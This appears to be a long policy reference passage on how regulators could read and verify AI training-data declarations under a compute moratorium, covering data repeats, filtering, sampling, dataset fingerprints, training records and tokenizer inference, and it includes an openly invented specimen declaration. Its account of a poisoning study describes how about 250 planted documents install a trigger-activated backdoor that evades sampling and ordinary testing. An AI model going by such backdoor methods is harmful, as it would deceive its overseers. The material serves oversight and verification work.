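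The usual shortcut is to find the best data mix in a shorter run and use it for the full run. With a short run one-sixteenth as long, this gave the largest model, with 1.17 billion parameters, a share of web text that was 85 percentage points away from the best one in the Wikipedia experiment and 70 points away in the PubMed one. In the short run, the model had seen the Wikipedia or PubMed text only a few times. Using the same mix in the full run repeated that text sixteen times as often, which no longer helped, so the best mix contained far more web text.

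Zhou and colleagues then cut the small dataset to one-sixteenth of its size as well, so that the number of repeats matched the full run. The error fell to 10 points for Wikipedia and 15 for PubMed. For the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, matching the repeats made the forecast from a single run worse. The ordinary method also did about as well once it had runs of two different lengths, which used 19% of the full run's tokens. Ignoring repeats can therefore make a forecast badly wrong, though other things matter too.

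A reviewer should ask for the number of unique tokens as well as training tokens. Suppose a medical applicant declares that abstracts make up 2% of a 1-trillion-token run, but holds only 120 million tokens of them. Each abstract would then appear about 167 times. Earlier work cited by Zhou and colleagues found that up to about four repeats are as good as new text, and that further repeats bring diminishing returns. The 2% would look like a serious medical component but contribute much less than 20 billion tokens of different medical papers would.

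Within those limits, the mix still indicates which skills a model will be relatively strong in. For example, at 300 billion tokens, MixtureVitae's average score was almost the same as FineWeb-Edu's, but it led by 13 points on MMLU and 28 on CommonsenseQA and trailed by an average of 5 on the other nine tests. A reviewer who had seen its large share of reasoning and instruction text could have guessed where it would lead, but not by how much.

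### What a declared absence is worth

Some applicants would declare that their data contains no text on a subject, such as cyber attacks, and ask the reviewer to conclude that the model will lack the skill. The filtering experiments suggest that this conclusion is sound if the text really is missing from every stage of training, but the claim that none is present is questionable.

Because of rounding, a subject with a declared share of 0.0% could take up nearly 3 billion tokens in a pre-training mix the size of Olmo 3's, about 25 times the size of the PubMed set in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues. A reviewer should treat a zero given without further detail as a sign that nobody measured the share.

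Classifiers also miss some of the text they are meant to remove. Nezhurina and colleagues treated Nemotron-CC-HQ as an English dataset, yet late in training the model trained on it scored above chance on a reading test in several other languages. On translated exam questions, it matched or beat EuroLLM, a multilingual model of the same size, in several languages. They suggest that skills learned in English may carry over, that quirks in the translated tests may help, or that the language filter may have let some foreign text through, but they can't say which. Under any of these explanations, a reviewer could not infer from "English data" that a model is English-only.

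A general web crawl also contains subject knowledge, so a developer who declares only "web pages" has included some biology in the training data, even if the form has no row for it. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for documents matching the keywords of exam questions and had a language model judge them. For college biology, they found an average of 2.67 documents per question that supported the correct answer and 0.17 that contradicted it.

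A model can get a skill that its new training data lacks from the starting model, a teacher model or a search tool. A developer's declaration that certain data is absent is therefore the strongest evidence when the developer trains from scratch, has measured how well its filter works and gives the model no outside tools. Even then, a reviewer should treat the declaration as a prediction and test it on the first checkpoint. If the model shows the missing skill, the definition of the excluded data was too narrow, the filter let some of it through or the declaration was false. Any of these is a reason to pause the run.

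### Is composition worth judging at all?

Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict a model's abilities before training, which leaves little reason to judge capability from a data summary. They propose a limit on training compute, set below the level at which they expect danger from current algorithms, partly to leave a margin for progress. If better data is worth a tenfold increase in compute, a low enough limit can allow for that without anyone measuring it. Their draft also provides for testing models trained in the approval band.

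Someone who holds this view could add that a composition test would falsely reassure reviewers, who would approve an ordinary-looking mix that turned out to be unusually good. Developers would also learn which entries attract questions and relabel their data. A FLOP figure is crude, but an applicant cannot improve it with careful wording, and inspectors can check it against the chips.

The other side can draw on the same draft. Scher and colleagues argue that the world must stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control the model's use as well as its training. Testing the finished model is therefore too late, and if a skill appears in the last stage of training, checkpoint tests can't detect it until the run is nearly over. Tests can also miss skills that testers didn't think to look for. A declaration that lists the tasks a model will practise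 shows testers where to look before the run starts.

These positions conflict less than they appear to. The sceptics are right that the data's composition can't justify an approval, because no field or formula can show that a model will be weak. But composition can still be a reason to question the applicant, since a false alarm only delays them by a few days and requires some extra tests, while a missed warning could do much more harm. The authority should therefore use the data fields only to justify earlier checkpoints, extra tests or a refusal, and never to raise a run's compute limit.

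### The fields, one by one

The ratings below are judgements based on the experiments above and in earlier sections. "Strong" means a reviewer could base a forecast on the field, "some" means the field would shift a forecast, and "weak" means it would rarely change one.

| Field | General level | Skills it will have | Skills it will lack | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, and tokens at each stage | Strong | Weak | None | The two inputs of a scaling law |
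| Total FLOP | Some | None | None | Sets the scale, but hides an unbalanced run |
| Named public datasets and versions | Some | Some | Weak | Reference models exist for many of them |
| Web crawl, licensed and user data | Weak | Weak | None | Shows how the developer got the text, not what is in it |
| Unique tokens and repeats | Some | Some | None | Heavily repeated text adds little |
| Subject mix | Weak | Some | Weak | Shows the direction of a skill, not its size |
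| Format mix | Some | Some | None | Instruction and reasoning text can lift exam scores |
| Languages | Weak | Some | Weak | Skills can appear in undeclared languages |
| Date of the newest data | None | None | Some | The model won't know later events unless it can search |
| Rules for selecting good text | Some | Weak | None | Shows that the developer raised quality, but not by how much |
| Synthetic data and teachers | Some | Strong | None | Shows which model's skills the developer wanted to copy |
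| Reinforcement learning tasks | Weak | Strong | Weak | States what the model practised |
| Filtering of hazardous content | None | None | Some | Depends on recall and on the amount left |
| Starting model | Strong | Strong | Some | The reviewer can test it before the run |

How informative the synthetic data entry is depends on the kind of data. The teacher model's name matters in distillation but seems to matter much less for rephrased web pages. *BeyondWeb* found that the quality of the rephrasing model did not predict the quality of the resulting data, and that rephrasing models larger than 3 billion parameters brought little further gain. A reviewer shouldn't read much into a famous name in the rephrasing row, but should still ask how many tokens the row covers.

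The date of the newest data is weak evidence of capability, but it affects how reliable the synthetic data field is. Mohri and colleagues expect the share of AI-written text in Common Crawl to grow, and they used only pages from before 2023. A developer who declares a crawl from 2026 and no synthetic data has probably trained on AI-written text anyway, without knowing which models wrote it.

Reinforcement learning tasks deserve a strong rating as evidence of capability, even without an experiment measuring their effect in each field, because the developer chose them to teach a skill. A medical applicant would be expected to list diagnosis tasks, but one that lists thousands of programming tasks should explain why a diagnostic model needs them. The list is much weaker evidence of which skills the model will lack, since the model could have learned unlisted skills in pre-training.

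The starting model is the only entry in the summary whose abilities the authority can test before deciding, because it already exists. The results can be treated as a minimum for what the new model could do. For the many exempted runs that would adapt an open model, a reviewer would learn more from an hour of carefully testing the starting model than from the rest of the data declaration, which would mainly show which skills the developer means to add.

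## Checking the summary against the data

A forecast based on a data declaration is unreliable if the declaration is false, and the developer who writes the declaration wants approval. A reviewer can check some entries using only the form, but most checks need access to the data, the training process or the finished model.

| Check | When it is possible | Access needed | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
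| Comparing the declared figures | Before training | The form, records of chip use | Simple arithmetic |
| Drawing a random sample of the text | Before training | The training data, on site | Standard statistics |
| Running the developer's classifiers again | Before training | The sample and the classifiers | Routine software |
| Fingerprint of the dataset | Filed before training, compared later | The data, briefly | Standard cryptography |
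| Record of the training process | During and after training | Data, code and saved copies of the model | Research systems, tested on small models |
| Evidence from the finished model | After training | The model's vocabulary or its output | Research methods, unreliable for single texts |

### Do the figures agree?

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so these three entries on the form can be checked against each other. Suppose an applicant declares 8 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens and 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives only 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, so the declared tokens account for about a third of the declared compute. Chip bookings help to show which figure is wrong. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 3 × 10²³ FLOP would occupy 480 Nvidia H100 chips for a week. If the applicant has booked that many chips for a week, the token count is probably too low.

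If the declared FLOP is too high for the declared tokens, the most likely innocent explanation is repetition, since three passes over the same 2 trillion tokens would take 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) reports that the main training run of a Turkish language model went twice through a corpus of 107.96 billion unique tokens. A developer who declared only the unique tokens would seem to have used twice the necessary compute. Reinforcement learning can also leave a gap, because the model uses compute to generate its attempts, and some developers count pilot runs or parts of the run that they had to repeat after a crash. If the declared FLOP is too low, the design may activate only part of the model for each token.

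If the three figures agree, the reviewer has learned only that the scale is plausible, because a developer could replace 100 billion tokens of news with 100 billion tokens of virology without changing any of them.

If the developer mixes its data from a recipe file, which sets in advance how much text the training software will take from each source, the reviewer can also compare the declared shares with that file, with almost no extra effort. The MoganBert team used such a file, and the shares it achieved were within 0.13 percentage points of its targets.

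### How many documents to draw

An inspector can check whether the text in a source matches its label by sampling it. The inspector has to choose the random numbers, because a developer who chose them could steer the sample away from awkward material. The sample should come from the final training mix, including any repeated text, not from the stored files.

A small sample is enough to check the declared share of a common subject. If the declaration lists virology as 4% of the tokens, software can pick 3,000 random positions in the training text and an expert can note the subject of the document around each one. The margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points, so the sample would reveal an error if the true share were 2% or 8%, but not if it were 4.5%.

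Rare documents need far more draws. If one document in N is hazardous, a single random draw misses with probability 1 − 1/N, and n draws all miss with probability

(1 − 1/N)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/N)

If one document in N is hazardous, an inspector has to draw about 3N documents at random to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one hazardous document. The developer with 1 billion documents in the worked example on filtering ended up with about one hazardous document in 200,000, so the inspector would have to draw about 600,000.

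By the same rule, if 600,000 draws turn up no hazardous documents, the inspector can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 200,000. A collection of a billion documents could still contain almost 5,000 hazardous ones.

One person would need about 30,000 hours to read a sample of 600,000 documents at 1,000 tokens each, so a classifier has to read them first. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, people will have to read about 6,000 of them, which takes about 300 hours. The classifier will also miss some hazardous documents, so if its recall is 95%, the inspector should draw about 630,000 documents instead of 600,000.

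The inspector could also scan the whole collection, since software does most of the reading and filtering takes little compute compared with training. A full scan is better than a random sample at finding material that the classifier recognises. The sample is still necessary because people can read some of the documents the classifier did not flag, which is the only way to discover a kind of hazardous text that nobody thought to look for.

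### What 250 documents can do

Some changes to a model come from so little text that no sample of a practical size would find it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

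The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to attack. The 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

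Because the number of documents stays at 250 as the collection grows, the required sample grows in proportion to the collection. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the 250, an inspector must sample about 1.2% (3/250) of all the documents. At 1,000 tokens per document, that is about 3 million documents for a collection of 260 billion tokens and 120 million for one of 10 trillion. The inspector would also have to recognise the document, and an ordinary page that breaks off into random words might look like a damaged file.

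The experiments used gibberish as a harmless stand-in for dangerous behaviour, though Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behaviour, and they did not test whether such behaviour would survive realistic post-training. It doesn't follow from these results that 250 documents could teach a model a complex laboratory skill.

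Still, the result means that sampling cannot confirm some declarations. Even an honest developer's data may contain planted text, because an outsider can put it on web pages that a crawler later collects. A developer who hid a small amount of text would be just as hard to catch. Testing a checkpoint won't reliably reveal the behaviour either, because the model acts normally unless the tester uses the trigger. A clean sample therefore supports statements about subjects and proportions, but not a statement that nobody has tampered with the data.

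### Running the classifiers again

Checking the declared subject mix takes little compute once the inspector has a sample. The inspector runs the developer's own classifiers on the sample, using the declared version and thresholds, and compares the resulting shares with the declared ones. A classifier with 140 million parameters, the size of the one in WebOrganizer, would need about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to process 600,000 documents of 1,000 tokens, which would take a single H100 chip a few minutes.

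In a sample this large, chance causes only small differences from the declared figures. Suppose the developer declares that 0.5% of the documents are about biology. The margin of error is about 0.02 percentage points, so a result of 0.9% means something is wrong. The developer may have made an innocent mistake, such as measuring before the last filter, so the reviewer can ask for a corrected declaration before judging the developer's honesty.

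A match shows that the developer has reported its classifier's output correctly, but the classifier may still be inaccurate. The authority could therefore run its own classifier on the same sample and have specialists read the documents that the two classifiers label differently. It could also keep a confidential set of hazardous documents and count how many the developer's filter catches. The set would have to include ordinary web pages as well as scientific papers.

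### Fixing the data before training

The checks so far cover only the data that the developer shows the inspector, and a developer could show one dataset and train on another. The cheapest safeguard is to file a fingerprint of the dataset with the declaration.

A fingerprint relies on a hash function, a standard cryptographic tool that turns any text into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that produce the same string. The developer hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one string remains, called the Merkle root. Changing any document would change the root. The developer can also prove that a document belongs to the dataset by supplying the intermediate strings that link it to the root, about 30 for a billion documents.

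*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger of this kind. The developer records a Merkle root computed from document IDs, a fingerprint of the initial parameters, a chain of entries made during training and a fingerprint of the final parameters. An auditor recomputes the root and follows the chain to check for alterations. Someone could change a document and keep its ID unless the ID is a hash of the text, so for a moratorium the authority should require hashes of the text.

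Many exempted runs would start from an open model. For these runs, the reviewer can hash the published model file and compare the result with the fingerprint of the developer's starting point. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to manage training data, explains that the starting point matters because a developer could train on private data before training on the declared data.

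For reinforcement learning, the developer can't fingerprint the text in advance because the model hasn't written it yet. The developer could still fingerprint the tasks and the code that grades them.

### Proving which data a model was trained on

A fingerprint shows that the dataset hasn't changed, but not that the developer trained on it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines this problem as proof of training data and proposes tests for it. The tests require the developer to hand over the data, the training code and the checkpoints saved during training.

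1. The developer computes the run's random seed from the hashes of the dataset. The seed determines the initial parameters and the order in which the model sees the documents. Changing one bit of the data would scramble the order, so the developer can't easily invent a second dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.
2. The checker measures how well each checkpoint predicts the text that the model has just processed. Models temporarily memorise recent text, so the score should peak at the checkpoint immediately after it.
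3. Where the scores or the size of the parameter changes look odd, the checker retrains that stretch of the run and compares the result.

With 1% of the data, the memorisation and ordering tests use about 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any retraining. For a run of 6 × 10²² FLOP, that is about 13 hours on 16 H100 chips. In experiments with a 124-million-parameter model, the tests detected several known ways of forging a training record, as well as cases where the developer had skipped part of the declared data.

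Undeclared additions are a bigger problem, and a reviewer under a moratorium would worry about them most. The checker can't test whether a model has memorised text that nobody has disclosed. Retraining a stretch of the run reveals an addition only if the checker picks the right stretch. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of extra text in a few places would escape detection, and that their method doesn't work for reinforcement learning.

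Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, try to close this gap by recording every update to the model instead of occasional checkpoints. After each update, their software multiplies the model's parameters by a fixed set of random directions and stores a hash of the result, along with hashes of the data used in that step. It signs each entry and links it to the one before, so nobody can rewrite the record without breaking the chain. It also replays a random selection of updates to check whether the declared data produces the recorded change. Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In a run with about 2 billion parameters, recording made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory.

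The same sampling rule applies to the replays. If the software replays 1% of updates, a developer with 300 false updates has a 95% chance of being caught, but one with 10 has only about a 10% chance. Replaying more updates raises the chance of catching false ones but takes more computation.

A reviewer can also use the record to find out whether a particular text was in the training data. An authority with a confidential list of dangerous documents could check each one against the record. This is probably the most useful feature for reviewers, though a hash matches only exact wording, so the check would miss translations and paraphrases.

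Liu and Sharma designed the system to settle disputes about scientific claims. Its practical version assumes that the developer can't tamper with a disguised program running on the developer's own machines. That assumption is reasonable for a university laboratory but much harder to justify for a state-backed company with a strong motive to cheat. It would be safer if inspectors had physical access to the chips, as Scher and colleagues propose, and installed the program themselves.

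Zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a computation was correct and don't reveal its inputs, would remove the need for that trust, but they are still far too slow for training. One system that Liu and Sharma cite needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of models in the approval band. *OVIG* (2026), another proposal for checking training, also calls current proof systems costly and hard to use at scale. It describes trusted hardware, in which the chip signs a report of what it ran, as an "important but incomplete" safeguard, because attackers may find ways around the chip's protections.

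*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by proving something about the finished model instead of its training. The developer commits to the parameters, then proves how well the model predicts passages an auditor has chosen. Generating the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the operations that the system covers. A reviewer could submit passages on virology and learn how well a secret model predicts them. A surprisingly good score would be a reason to ask more questions, but it would not show where the knowledge came from.

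### What a tokenizer reveals

The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is sometimes public even when everything else about a model is secret, because customers pay by the token and want to estimate their bills. Developers build it from a sample of text. The standard method starts with single bytes, merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The order of the merges therefore shows what was common in the sample. In the tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, a strong sign that the sample contained a lot of computer code.

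*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2024) estimates the mix of categories in a tokenizer's training data from the order in which the tokenizer merged pairs of tokens. The pair merged at each step must have been more frequent than any other pair at that point. Given sample texts for each category, a solver finds the mix that best satisfies all these conditions, which takes between a few minutes and a day. On tokenizers that the researchers trained on known mixes of languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. For five broad sources, such as books, code and academic papers, it was about 1.3 points, because English texts from different sources share most of their vocabulary.

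The method estimated that the data used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer was 63% code, and that the data used for GPT-4o's was 39% non-English text. If an applicant trained a new tokenizer on its own data and declared 5% code, an estimate of 60% would be a serious warning sign.

But the tokenizer's training text may differ from the model's. Meta reported that about 82% of the data for its first LLaMA model came from web crawls and 4.5% from books, while Hayase and colleagues estimated 11% web text and 23% books for the tokenizer. They suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a different mix. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless lists LLaMA's tokenizer as trained on the model's pre-training data. Hayase and colleagues seem more likely to be right, because the gap is far too large to be a typical error of their method.

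Tokenizer reuse is a more common obstacle. Meta extended the GPT-3.5 tokenizer for Llama 3, and several open models share one that EleutherAI built. An exempted run that starts from an open model would normally keep that model's tokenizer, which would give no information about the new data. Even a new tokenizer gives no information about post-training data. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026), a later study, calls the method's results coarse-grained because they cover whole languages, domains or sources. The method therefore probably can't give a reviewer a reliable figure for a subject as narrow as virology.

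### Estimating the mix from a model's output

A method that works on the model itself could cover models with inherited tokenizers. *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) has a model write text in response to neutral prompts, sorts the text with a classifier and corrects for the classifier's known errors, such as mistaking one programming language for another. It scores the estimated mix of training data by its overlap with the true mix, where 100% is a perfect match.

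| Categories | Models tested | Overlap with the true mix |
|---|---|---|
| 6 broad sources | OLMo, LLaMA and Amber, 1 to 65 billion parameters | 79% to 95% |
| 17 narrower sources | GPT-Neo and Pythia, 2.7 to 12 billion | 62% to 66% |
| 87 programming languages | StarCoder, 15.5 billion | 30% |

An overlap of 62% means that the estimate puts 38% of the text in the wrong category. The method also assumes that the auditor knows the complete list of categories, so it can't discover a source missing from that list. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* describes a related approach that combines a model's output with data mixing laws, which adds the errors of those formulas. Methods like these could show a reviewer that a declaration is badly wrong, such as when a supposedly medical model was trained mainly on code. They need no access to the data and little compute, so they make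 a sensible last check on the finished model.

### Was this text in the training data?

Membership tests only try to determine whether the developer trained on a particular text. Most of them rely on a model assigning slightly higher probability to text it was trained on. Researchers usually report a score called the AUC, which is the chance that a test ranks a text from the training data above one that wasn't in it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

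Membership inference tests have performed poorly on language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used one of the strongest tests known, which compares the target with many reference models that the tester must train. On models with up to 1 billion parameters, the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Tests that take less compute because they skip the reference models were brittle, and some did little better than guessing.

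Tong and colleagues explain why even published scores may be unreliable. Evaluating a test properly means training a large model from scratch with and without certain texts, which few researchers can afford. Most use a model that somebody else trained, and they may be wrong about which texts were in its training data. The team therefore turned to tokenizers, which are cheap to train, and tested for whole datasets instead of single texts. Their best method reached an AUC of 0.771, and larger datasets were easier to detect.

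An AUC of 0.77 is good enough to suggest where an inspector should look, but not to accuse a developer of lying, because the test would rank an unused dataset above a used one almost a quarter of the time. A negative result is even less useful to an applicant who wants to prove that a hazardous text was absent. The fingerprint and the training record are much better evidence on both points, but the authority has to require them before training begins.

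### Checking data that must stay secret

Scher and colleagues list the risk of leaking sensitive information among the drawbacks of their verification scheme. Sampling is the most intrusive check because people read the documents. For hospital notes, the authority could require that the readers be doctors bound by confidentiality, that they read the notes on the hospital's premises, and that only the counts leave. If patients' consent or national law rules out even that, software could classify the notes, but nobody would know how often it misclassified them.

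*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an earlier proposal for verifying limits on training, would keep all raw data from the verifier. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of its training record. The full record goes to a computer cluster that both sides trust, which checks it against the hashes and runs the agreed tests. It would be difficult to find a cluster that both Washington and Beijing would trust with a leading company's data.

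Cryptography might eventually do the same without a shared cluster. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer first commits to its dataset and model. Auditors can later request the result of any function on them, with a proof that the developer computed it correctly. If the function were a subject classifier, a reviewer could confirm the subject mix without seeing any documents. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a model's answers to its training dataset while keeping the dataset and parameters private, which might help an authority confirm that a hospital is using the approved model. Neither system can replace a person reading a sample, because a classifier can run correctly and still mislabel documents.

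Even the fingerprints can reveal what is in the training data. If a developer filed a hash for every document, anyone who saw the list could hash a book or a news article and learn whether the developer had used it. The developer can avoid this by filing only the Merkle root and revealing individual documents when an inspector asks for them. The training record is harder to protect because, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* points out, a verifier has to decrypt even encrypted checkpoints to run the checks. A commercial model's checkpoints are usually worth more than its training data, so inspectors should run these checks inside the training facility and take away only the results.

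## A specimen declaration, filled in and read

The developer, the model and all the figures in this case are invented, but the rules come from the draft by Scher and colleagues and from the EU's template.

A developer wants to train a language model that summarises hospital notes and answers doctors' questions about treatment. The model would have 20 billion parameters and train on 2.5 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule of thumb. That is 30 times the level at which the draft requires approval but under a third of the ceiling, so the run would be legal without an exemption. The developer applies for a medical exemption anyway because the draft lets the authority presume approval for such runs, in which case the reviewer would need a reason to refuse.

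### Who sees each entry

Each entry on the form has one of three levels of disclosure. Anyone can read a public entry. A confidential entry goes to the authority and, under the draft, can also go to the US and Chinese governments. An on-site entry stays in the training facility, where inspectors read it under supervision.

How widely each item is disclosed depends on what disclosure could damage. The proportions of the mix are a trade secret, but a reviewer needs them, so they go to the authority. Patients' notes are private, and a list of dangerous search terms could help an attacker, so both stay on site. Everything else can be public. Publication also helps enforcement, because Scher and colleagues rely partly on whistleblowers, and employees can't contradict a declaration they haven't seen.

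The EU has a precedent for sorting entries this way. The *Model Documentation Form* marks each item for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model, and sometimes sets a different precision for each. The AI Office gets the number of parameters to two significant figures, while the others get a range, which for this model would be 15 to 50 billion. For compute, national authorities get only the order of magnitude. That range and order of magnitude fit any token count from about 0.3 trillion to 11 trillion, so a reader could not use them to check the arithmetic. The reviewer needs the exact numbers, even if the public gets the rounded ones.

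### The completed form

The EU column shows the minimum that the template would require if the Commission treated the model as general-purpose, which is debatable for a medical model. Developers can volunteer more, and Blankvoort and colleagues noted that SpeakLeash used an optional comment box to describe the purpose of its Polish legal data.

| The run | Developer's entry | EU summary | Level and reason |
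|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarising hospital notes, answering doctors' questions | No field | Public |
| Starting model | None; trained from scratch | "Not applicable" | Public |
| Parameters | 20 billion | No field | Authority (trade secret); range public |
| Training tokens | Pre-training 2.5 trillion; post-training 50 million | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Authority (trade secret); rounded total public |
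| Unique tokens and bytes | 2.125 trillion tokens; 9.6 trillion bytes | No field | Authority (trade secret) |
| FLOP and chips | 3 × 10²³ FLOP; 240 Nvidia H100 chips for four weeks | No field | Authority (trade secret); order of magnitude public |
| Fingerprint of the data | Merkle root, filed before the start | No field | Public; reveals no text |

The next table lists the sources, each source's share of the training tokens, and the subjects. Corvid-3, the model that wrote the reasoning traces, is fictional, like the rest of the specimen.

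| Sources and subjects | Developer's entry | EU summary | Level and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web | 1.375 trillion (55%); eight editions of Common Crawl; file of domains | Common Crawl named, no domains | Editions public; domains and tokens to the authority (trade secret) |
| Biomedical papers | 360 billion (14.4%), of which 90 billion unique | Dataset named | Name public; tokens to the authority (trade secret) |
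| Hospital notes | 140 billion (5.6%), of which 35 billion unique; 11 hospitals, 2012 to 2024 | "Yes" to private datasets, general description | Hospitals and tokens to the authority (trade secret); notes on site (privacy) |
| Code | 250 billion (10%) from public repositories | Dataset named | Name public; tokens to the authority (trade secret) |
| Rephrased web pages | 300 billion (12%); open model with 3 billion parameters | "Yes" to synthetic data, model named | Authority (trade secret) |
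| Textbooks and practice cases | 75 billion (3%); open model with 70 billion parameters | Same | Authority (trade secret) |
| Reasoning traces | 50 million (0.002%); 5,000 answers from Corvid-3, version of 12 May; its compute unknown; to improve clinical reasoning; kept only questions a pilot model got wrong | Corvid-3 named, perhaps | Authority (trade secret); traces on site |
| User data, commissioned examples, reinforcement learning tasks | None | "No" to user data and other sources | Public |
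| Subject mix | Medicine 23%, code 12%, biology 5%, chemistry 2%, text about AI systems 0.6%, AI research 0.4%, cyber security 0.3%; a document can count twice | Types of content, no shares | Authority (trade secret) |
| Subject classifiers | Versions, error rates, results on the authority's fixed sample | No field | Authority (trade secret) |
| Selection of good text | Top 40% of web pages by quality score | Not required | Authority (trade secret) |
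| Formats | 9% questions and answers, 4% step-by-step reasoning | No field | Authority (trade secret) |
| Languages and newest data | English and German; June 2026 | Same | Public |

For filtering, the EU summary would contain only a general description of measures against illegal content.

| Filtering | Developer's entry | Level and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Methods for making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons; tools for cyber attacks | Public |
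| Coverage | All pre-training sources, but not the reasoning traces | Public |
| Method and amount removed | Blocklist, then classifier; 15 million whole documents, about 15 billion tokens | Public |
| Recall and precision | 93% and 1.3% | Authority (danger) |
| Amount left | 10 to 25 million tokens | Authority (danger) |
| Kept on purpose | 6 billion tokens on viruses and poisons, for treating patients; weights stay on the developer's servers | Authority (danger) |
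| Use of removed text | None | Authority (danger) |
| Effect | Filtered pilot model scored 26% on the excluded subjects, unfiltered one 31%; clinical scores equal; 0.2 million tokens of fine-tuning undid the difference | Authority (danger) |
| Working materials | Blocklist, full rules, classifier, examples that got through | On site (danger) |

A reader would learn little about this run from the EU summary. The size band spans a factor of 10,000, and most other answers are yes, no or the name of a dataset. The summary wouldn't list any websites, because the European Commission requires domains only for pages that the provider crawled itself or had others crawl for it, and Common Crawl counts as a public dataset.

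The summary might also omit some of the synthetic data. The Commission's definition excludes the use of AI models "to clean or enrich data", so the developer could argue that its 300 billion rephrased tokens don't count. If the developer had downloaded the reasoning traces from a public repository, it would report them as a public dataset. It must name only public datasets that exceed 3% of its public text, or about 51 billion tokens. The traces are a thousandth of that size, so the summary might not mention Corvid-3.

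### Which entries fit, and which decide nothing

The parameters, tokens and FLOP agree. The chip booking is harder to judge, because 240 H100 chips running at full speed for four weeks could do 6 × 10²³ FLOP, twice what the developer declared. Chips rarely run at full speed, and Scher and colleagues assume 50% use when they estimate training costs, so the gap is not suspicious by itself. But if the chips ran near full speed, a second run of the same size would fit in the booking, so the reviewer should ask for the usage logs.

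The papers and hospital notes fit the purpose. They make up 20% of the training tokens but only 6% of the unique ones, because the developer trains on them four times. Four passes over the same text are still about as useful as training on new text, so 20% is a fair description of their share of the training.

However, the medical text doesn't make this a narrow model. With the invented scaling-law constants used earlier in this reference, the model's loss would be about 1.96. Removing all 500 billion medical tokens and changing nothing else would give a loss on general text of about 1.97, so the model would be almost as good at general language without the data that justifies its exemption. The reviewer can conclude that the model will know medicine, but not that its abilities will be limited to medicine.

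Several entries don't affect the decision, including the languages, the date of the newest data, the name Common Crawl and the 55% share of general web text, which almost any language model needs. The entries marked "None" are useful because inspectors can test them. For example, if the entry for reinforcement learning is "None" but inspectors find a program for grading the model's attempts in the training code, the declaration is wrong or out of date.

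### Code, hospital notes and the filter

The code needs an explanation, because this supposedly medical model would train on 10% code, while Olmo 3, a general-purpose model, trained on 6.9% code from GitHub. The developer may have a good answer, perhaps that the model has to write queries for hospital databases. The reviewer could test that answer by asking for a pilot model trained without the code. If the clinical scores hardly change, the code is there for some other reason.

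The hospital notes clearly fit the purpose, but they are the most private data in the run. According to TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator found that developers had used vague statements, such as that training data "may incidentally include personal data". It also expects developers to consider less intrusive options, such as synthetic data. A privacy regulator might therefore push the developer to replace real notes with notes written by an AI model, which would give the moratorium's reviewer another teacher model to assess. If the real notes stay on a secure site, they are probably the better choice for a moratorium, since their origin is known and they contain nothing learned from a stronger model.

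By the developer's middle estimate, the filter left about 17 million hazardous tokens in the data, more than 80 times the number needed to undo the filter in the pilot. This would be alarming if the developer planned to release the weights, but they stay on its servers, so outsiders can't fine-tune the model. The reviewer can therefore accept the filter if the recall figure is sound. A later decision to release the weights would need a new review.

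### The smallest source

The reasoning traces are the smallest source, at 0.002% of the training tokens. One pass over them takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or six minutes on 16 H100 chips. A reviewer who went through the sources from largest to smallest would reach them last, and a rule that required questions only about sources above 1% of the tokens would not cover them.

Yet the data on this line could change the model more than any other line's data of similar size, and possibly more than some data thousands of times larger. The s1 student needed only 1,000 examples from a stronger model, and this developer has 5,000. The training compute of the developer's teacher model is unknown, so the reviewer should assume it was above the ceiling. Training on another model's traces might also need to be on the list of approved techniques.

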